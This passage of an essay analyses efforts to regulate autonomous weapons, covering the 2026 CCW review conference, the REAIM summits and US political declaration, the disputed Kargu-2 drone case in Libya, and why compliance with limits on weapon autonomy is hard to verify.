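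Before they wrote about the Campaign's message, Solovyeva and Hynek considered resistance to a ban in *Operations of power in autonomous weapon systems*, where they use an analysis of power to assess the prospects for regulation. They treat ethics and law as social structures that weaponized AI both becomes embedded in and changes. They observe that attempts to establish a ban intensified along with "acts of resistance and blocking coalitions". In the CCW, however, a single state can block a text, and allies mainly help it share the blame.

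### The Seventh Review Conference in November 2026

According to a United Nations transcript, the GGE's chair told the conference's preparatory committee that the group had adopted its final report by consensus on 4 September 2026. Anna Hehir of the Future of Life Institute, a US non-profit that supports binding rules, told Reuters that the United States and Russia had weakened the text and would probably try to do the same in November.

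A large majority of states supported a treaty before the conference began. Stop Killer Robots had counted more than 70 states, 66 of them CCW parties, that were ready to negotiate on the basis of the GGE's text. Seven governments (Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama) had proposed starting negotiations, according to ABC News' *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026). The conference's chair suggested a two-year mandate to negotiate a binding protocol. By the end of the conference, around 100 countries backed binding rules, according to Geo News' *States agree to UN talks aiming to regulate 'killer robots' by 2028* (2026).

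The United States preferred guidelines and proposed five years of talks towards a non-binding agreement. Russia did not announce a position in advance, although it had resisted binding rules before. Verity Coyle of Human Rights Watch told Reuters that Britain, France and Germany had proposed to negotiate an instrument and leave its legal status open.

A dispute with Russia over observers' rights disrupted the opening day of the conference, according to Arete News' *Russia stalls talks as countries push for autonomous weapons treaty* (2026). A senior Western diplomat had told Reuters that Russia planned to stop the European Union, an observer, from speaking.

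*Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* (Løvold, 2026) gives the most detailed account of what followed. Løvold writes for Lex International, which campaigns for stronger international law, and some of the account of the closed sessions is second-hand. A clear majority supported the two-year mandate early in the week, and a dozen states wanted a one-year deadline. By Thursday evening, all the operative parts were in square brackets, which diplomats use to mark disputed wording. "Consider and formulate" had appeared as an alternative to "negotiate", and "instrument or instruments" as an alternative to "protocol".

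On Friday afternoon the proposal became a "framework protocol", which would mainly codify existing law. Few delegates seemed to know what that meant, since the CCW is already a framework with protocols attached. During the night the majority gave up the word "protocol" and accepted an instrument with both binding and non-binding elements. At about two in the morning a weaker text appeared, which dropped the promise of a treaty and proposed to "negotiate, by consensus, an instrument, including prohibitions and restrictions".

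Russia still refused, reportedly objecting to the words "negotiate" and "prohibitions and restrictions". Its head of delegation reportedly had no instructions from Moscow to accept any negotiations. By half past three, "elaborate" had replaced "negotiate", and the reference to prohibitions and restrictions had been removed. The conference ended after four o'clock on Saturday, 21 November, with an agreement to "elaborate, by consensus, an instrument" by 2028. Members left open whether the instrument will be legally binding.

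The majority could have refused to make more concessions, but the GGE's mandate was about to run out and would have lapsed without a new text. That would have hurt the treaty's supporters much more than Russia. Besides giving Russia a veto, the consensus rule therefore put pressure on everyone else to meet its terms.

The title of Løvold's article blames both Russia and the United States, and Løvold concludes that they got what they had sought. That is truer of Russia, which made the last refusals in the account. The United States had asked for five years and a non-binding result, but members agreed on two years and did not rule out a binding one. One diplomat quoted by Geo News took some comfort from this, saying that a protocol "remains a possibility, and with a short-term mandate". Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, called the outcome a "significant achievement" but acknowledged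 that the glass might be half empty.

In the 2021 mandate, members asked the GGE to "elaborate" possible measures by consensus, and five years later they agreed to "elaborate" an instrument, still by consensus. They now expect to produce a single document by a fixed date, but they have not decided what it will contain or whether it will be binding.

Solovyeva and Hynek prefer an expert debate with a "less ambitious, lowest common denominator strategy". The GGE resembles such a debate in form, and its consensus rule has forced it to look for a common denominator since 2017. The results are the guiding principles, a provisional description of the weapons and the new mandate. Solovyeva and Hynek could object that they want a debate led by knowledge, while the GGE's members follow national interests. But states have to approve whatever the experts propose, and in November 2026 Russia would not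 accept even the word "negotiate".

### A treaty without the main military powers

Ingvild Bode and colleagues (2023), in *Prospects for the global governance of autonomous weapons*, are more hopeful. They compare how China, Russia and the United States develop these weapons and behave in the CCW, and accept that the differences make agreement difficult, especially in a forum that requires consensus. They argue that regulation is still possible if a state or group of states leads a process outside the CCW, as others did for earlier weapons. They also argue that without legal rules, the practices of the states that use autonomous weapons will determine how much human control people come to regard as normal.

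One option for willing states is to call a conference under Article 8 of the CCW. The Campaign counts 66 members ready to negotiate, one more than the majority required. However, those governments had not promised to force a conference against Russian and American opposition, and if two of them hesitated, there would no longer be a majority.

The General Assembly offers another route. The precedent is the Arms Trade Treaty, which Solovyeva and Hynek studied in their work on small arms. Iran, North Korea and Syria blocked consensus on that treaty in March 2013, and the Assembly adopted it by vote a few days later. An independent conference, like the one that produced the landmine treaty, would avoid the UN's procedures. Each route depends on governments willing to organise the talks, and the seven that made the November proposal are the obvious candidates.

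A treaty that the United States, Russia and Israel refused to join would still have some effect. Its members could not build or buy the prohibited weapons, so manufacturers would lose customers. The treaty could also set a public standard for human control before battlefield practice does. It would do little to prevent an accidental war between two major powers' automated systems, because neither power would be a member.

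Members might also leave the treaty. In 2025 Estonia, Finland, Latvia, Lithuania and Poland decided to leave the landmine convention because they feared an attack by Russia, which had never joined it. If Sauer is right about the military value of autonomy, states with a hostile neighbour outside the treaty will have a stronger reason to leave or not to join.

Much therefore depends on countries such as Britain, France and Germany. All three joined the landmine and cluster munitions treaties, and they have large arms industries and allies who might follow them. If they joined a new treaty, it would restrain some important producers instead of covering mostly states that do not make these weapons. Their November proposal left open whether new rules should be binding, so it is uncertain whether they would support a binding treaty elsewhere. The new mandate also gives them a reason to delay the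 decision until 2028, when the Geneva talks are due to finish.

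## Non-binding rules and the problem of checking compliance

In November 2026, CCW members agreed to draft an instrument by 2028. It may be soft law, meaning a text that states endorse without being legally bound by it. States have already endorsed several such texts on military AI. Solovyeva and Hynek's recommendation overlaps only partly with soft law.

### What Solovyeva and Hynek recommend

At the end of their article on the Campaign, Solovyeva and Hynek suggest an institutionalised expert debate with "a less ambitious, lowest common denominator strategy". They want knowledge of the weapons to guide this debate, rather than the moral aims that guided the Campaign. They write only that this approach "may well constitute the preferred model of arms control" for autonomous weapons. They suggest it largely because strong stigmatization has not produced a ban. They also consider autonomous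 weapons even harder to regulate than cyberweapons, whose complexity other researchers had already identified as an obstacle. They do not say who would take part, what the minimum rules would contain or how anyone would check compliance.

A lowest-common-denominator approach limits how much an agreement demands, whereas soft law concerns whether it is legally binding. The 1995 protocol on blinding lasers is binding but covers one narrow type of weapon. A treaty that banned only the weapons in Russia's 2018 definition would also be binding, even if it restricted very little. A non-binding political declaration could call for human control over every attack. Solovyeva and Hynek do not choose between binding and non-binding rules.

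Governments disagree about whether a minimal agreement is worth having. *Towards Multilateral Policy on Autonomous Weapon Systems*, a SIPRI report by Blanchard and Goussac (2025), draws on confidential interviews with state representatives from every UN regional group. One interviewee would not accept a ban on "non-existent" weapons. Blanchard and Goussac think such objections may come from a fear that states with modest ambitions would claim that such a ban fulfilled their duty. Other interviewees thought a minimal agreement was better than none because states could add to it later. The 2019 guiding principles give some support to both views, because the GGE kept working from them but states still have no new binding rule.

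### The REAIM summits

The main soft-law process is a series of summits on Responsible AI in the Military Domain (REAIM), which the Netherlands and South Korea started in 2023. Companies, academics and campaigners attend alongside governments. The journal accepted Solovyeva and Hynek's article in December 2022, two months before the first summit, so any judgment of how well REAIM fits their recommendation is an inference.

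The first summit, in The Hague, ended with a Call to Action. According to the Spanish Ministry of Foreign Affairs, the principles from the early summits were compliance with international law, human responsibility for military AI, and appropriate human judgement over the use of force. More than 50 countries, including the United States and China, endorsed the 2023 text, according to *The Uncertain Future of the REAIM Summit* (2026), a commentary from RSIS, a research school in Singapore. But according to a Reuters report in Dawn, *US, China opt out of joint declaration on AI use in military*, China endorsed neither of the first two texts. The organisers did not invite Russia in 2023 or 2024.

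In Seoul in 2024, more than 60 countries endorsed a twenty-point Blueprint for Action. They agreed that people remain responsible for the effects of military AI and that states should set up national strategies and standards for it. Blanchard and Goussac point out that, on new measures, the endorsers committed only to further discussion. Both consider the REAIM texts too general to have a normative effect. Even so, China refused to endorse the Blueprint. According to Just Security, it objected mainly to wording on human involvement in decisions to use nuclear weapons.

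The third summit took place in A Coruña, Spain, on 4 and 5 February 2026, and its Pathways to Action are more practical. REAIM invites states to carry out legal reviews of AI-enabled weapons, test systems for defined uses, train the people who operate them and keep audit trails that include incident reports. States should also consider digital forensics and clear procedures for post-operation investigations. Internationally, they may share their methods of legal review and explore visits to each other's facilities, but only "where feasible and consistent with national security", so a government can refuse every visit without departing from the text.

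At the summit, 35 of the 85 states attending endorsed the document. The list of endorsing states in the Spanish Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *A Coruña Declaration* (2026) later grew to 45. It includes Britain, France, Germany, Ukraine, Pakistan, and two countries whose weapons Solovyeva and Hynek discuss, South Korea and Türkiye. The United States, China, Russia, India and Israel are not on the list.

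Horowitz and Kahn, in *Military AI Adoption Is Outpacing Global Cooperation*, and RSIS both link the fall in support to worsening relations between the United States and Europe. China's absence also suggests that the wording was not decisive, because the A Coruña text does not mention nuclear weapons, the subject of China's main objection in 2024. This is a bad sign for a lowest-common-denominator approach, which assumes that states will sign once the parts they dislike are removed.

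The A Coruña document also omits two ideas close to what Solovyeva and Hynek had suggested: a permanent dialogue mechanism and a central network of experts. A global commission set up through REAIM had recommended both in September 2025. RSIS attributes the omission to the cost of keeping new international bodies running, and notes that the summit closed without any indication of whether there would be another.

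Stop Killer Robots (2026) objects that the texts from The Hague and Seoul contain no binding rules and do not even recommend new legal safeguards. Horowitz and Kahn see more value in the REAIM summits. They argue that militaries are adopting AI much faster than diplomats can negotiate, and that militaries currently want to learn how to use it safely. In their view, REAIM connects the diplomats with the people fielding the systems, and middle powers should continue it whether or not the United States and China take part.

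### The US-led political declaration

The United States presented its own political declaration at the Hague summit in February 2023 and published a revised version that November. Endorsements rose from 32 states at the start of November to 54 by March 2024. China, Russia and North Korea had not endorsed the declaration when Asia Business Daily's *46 Countries Including South Korea and the US Urge Responsible Use* reported on the revised text.

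The declaration contains ten measures for "military AI capabilities", a term that covers intelligence analysis and payroll software as well as weapons. Senior officials should oversee the development and deployment of systems whose failure would have serious consequences. Each system should have a well-defined use, and states should test it throughout its life. States should train operators well enough that they do not trust the systems blindly. They should also be able to switch off a system that behaves in unintended ways.

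Steene and Jenks (2023) explain each of the declaration's measures in a commentary published that November. Steene, a Pentagon adviser, helped to develop the declaration. They stress that the declaration adds no legal obligations. One measure requires military AI to be auditable, but only by a state's own defence personnel, and they state that the measure is not meant to open the records to outsiders. Endorsers also promise to release "appropriate information" about what they have done, but each decides for itself what is appropriate.

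The declaration's endorsers held their first plenary in Washington in March 2024 and planned three working groups, according to Akin Gump's *State Department Hosts Inaugural Plenary Meeting on Responsible Military Use of AI* (2024). *The Next Step in Military AI Multilateralism* (2024), from the Washington think tank CNAS, called the declaration a blueprint for a growing consensus. Two years later, Horowitz and Kahn described the United States as stepping back from leadership. They called the declaration's training and assistance for other states work "previously done" and suggested that REAIM take it over.

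The 2023 Call to Action comes closest to a lowest common denominator, if RSIS is right that both the United States and China accepted it. The declaration's working groups look more like an institutionalised expert debate, although only endorsers may join them. Neither process included Russia, which made the last refusals in Geneva in November 2026. Of the soft-law options still active, REAIM with a permanent expert network would best fit Solovyeva and Hynek's recommendation. Without the leading military powers, however, its members would mostly learn what they already agree on.

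### The Kargu-2 in Libya

Libya and Türkiye have both endorsed the U.S. State Department's *Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy* (2023). Three years earlier, a Turkish-made drone in Libya was the subject of a dispute that shows how hard it is to check compliance with any rule on autonomy, binding or not.

The UN Panel of Experts and the manufacturer, STM, gave conflicting accounts of whether the Kargu-2 drone could attack without an operator. Solovyeva and Hynek doubt that anyone can easily establish which mode it was in during the reported attack of March 2020.

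The panel's statement that operators had programmed such weapons to attack without a data link could describe more than one kind of attack. An operator might have chosen a target on a screen and let the drone finish the attack without a radio link, much as a pilot fires a missile that guides itself to the target. Or the drone might have searched an area and selected a person by itself. Only the second would make it an autonomous weapon by Solovyeva and Hynek's definition. If STM is right, neither happened, and an operator stayed in control throughout. The wreckage and the victim's wounds could look the same in all three cases.

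STM's statements cannot settle the matter either. Solovyeva and Hynek point out that development is very secretive and that a maker may gain from understating or exaggerating a weapon's autonomy. They think STM may have understated what the Kargu-2 could do. But they also mention a company video advertising a "customizable" detonation range, which they take to mean that someone sets the range beforehand. They do not claim to know what happened in Libya.

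They make this point about how to read reports on weapons, but do not discuss its consequences for arms control. A maker that understates a weapon's autonomy can hide a violation, while one that exaggerates it may lead a rival to believe that someone has broken the rules and to stop observing them too. Stigma could make concealment worse, because the more shameful autonomous weapons become, the more a company gains by denying that it sells them.

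### Why inspecting the drone does not settle the question

In 2018, Solovyeva and Hynek cited other writers' warning that a state could change a weapon's software soon after an inspection. The Kargu-2 shows how this would work.

Suppose a treaty permitted remotely piloted drones but banned drones that select human targets. A state might be able to switch a drone from the banned mode to the permitted one before an inspection. A limit on large missiles is easier to check because an inspector can count them against the limit, and a hidden extra missile is a violation whatever its settings.

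An inspector who opened up a small attack drone would find a camera, a processor, a radio and an explosive charge. Both a remotely piloted drone and one that switches to choosing its own targets may need all four. The difference is in the program, which the inspector could ask to examine, but the owner would worry about revealing how to jam or deceive the drone. In *Artificial Intelligence and Arms Control*, Scharre and Lamberth (2022) describe this as a general problem, because the openness that reassures a rival can also expose weaknesses in one's own forces.

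Even full access to a drone's software might not let an inspector verify compliance. A neural network stores what it has learned as a large set of numbers, and reading them does not reveal what the drone will attack on a battlefield. The inspector would have to test the drone, but a test covers only the situations the inspector thought of, and the owner could install a different version of the software afterwards.

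Some weapons need no new software to operate autonomously. The operators of South Korea's SGR-A1 and of the Kalashnikov module can switch the autonomous mode on or off. An inspector who found this mode might still not be able to tell whether anyone had used it. A treaty could ban the mode instead of its use, but states would then have to give up a capability that many want in case an enemy jams their radio links.

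### Limits that outsiders could check

Scharre and Lamberth studied past attempts at arms control, both successful and unsuccessful, to judge what might be possible for AI. They wrote about military AI in general, four years before the latest Geneva decision. They think that a ban on all military uses of AI is probably infeasible but that states could restrict particular uses. In their account, military value matters most to whether states want an agreement. Whether an agreement can last depends on four further conditions: the line between what is allowed and what is not must be clear, states must be able to respect it in war, they must be able to verify that others respect it, and the number of states whose cooperation is essential should be small.

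Scharre and Lamberth think a state can sometimes verify compliance through its own intelligence services, without inspectors, if enough of what its rivals do is visible. This probably helps the ban on blinding lasers, which they count as a success, because soldiers with permanent eye injuries would be evidence of a breach. Autonomous weapons cause no characteristic wound, which makes them hard to stigmatize and also makes their illegal use hard to detect.

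Scharre and Lamberth also argue that fear of enemy reprisal restrains armies during a war much more than international condemnation does. A government can respond in kind only if it knows that the other side has broken the rule. After an attack like the one reported in Libya, it would have to either let a possible violation pass or retaliate on suspicion.

Scharre and Lamberth's criteria favour limits on things that people can see from outside. States could, for example, limit the number, size or range of armed drones, or allow autonomous sentry guns only in fenced zones closed to civilians. Satellites and observers could check at least part of this. They could not check whether a person had made a real decision before each attack, although the Campaign and many governments most want to protect human control. These examples apply the criteria, but neither Scharre and Lamberth nor Solovyeva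 and Hynek propose them.

One treaty could contain both kinds of rule. Blanchard and Goussac report growing support for a "two-tiered" approach, which would ban weapons that would be unlawful in all circumstances and restrict the rest. The restrictions could include limits on how many weapons a state has or where it may use them. The duty to keep human control would still depend largely on trust, but a state that violated it would have fewer weapons or fewer places to use them.

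Another approach is to ensure that each attack leaves better evidence. Blanchard and Goussac note that in 2024 Morris Tidball-Binz, the UN special rapporteur on extrajudicial executions, recommended monitoring the use of autonomous weapons and ensuring that investigators can attribute every use to someone. The audit trails and digital forensics in the A Coruña text could serve the same purpose. In Libya, such records might have shown whether an operator chose the target.

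The Kargu-2 would be a difficult case even then. A drone that explodes on its target is likely to destroy any record it carries. The operator's equipment on the ground would hold a copy, but if the drone attacked without a data link, that copy would not cover the attack, which is the part investigators would need most. The instructions loaded before launch would survive, but the side accused of the violation would have them.

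A partial technical remedy would be for a state to send an outside body a digital fingerprint of the instructions before each launch. The fingerprint is a short code computed from the instruction file, and it would no longer match if anyone edited the file. The code would reveal nothing about the mission. If a dispute arose later, the state could hand over the file and investigators could confirm that it was the original. The method would not expose a launch that the state had never registered, and it would work only if the state agreed to hand over the file. The endorsers of the A Coruña text have not promised to do so, and a government can therefore keep complete records of its attacks without showing them to anyone.
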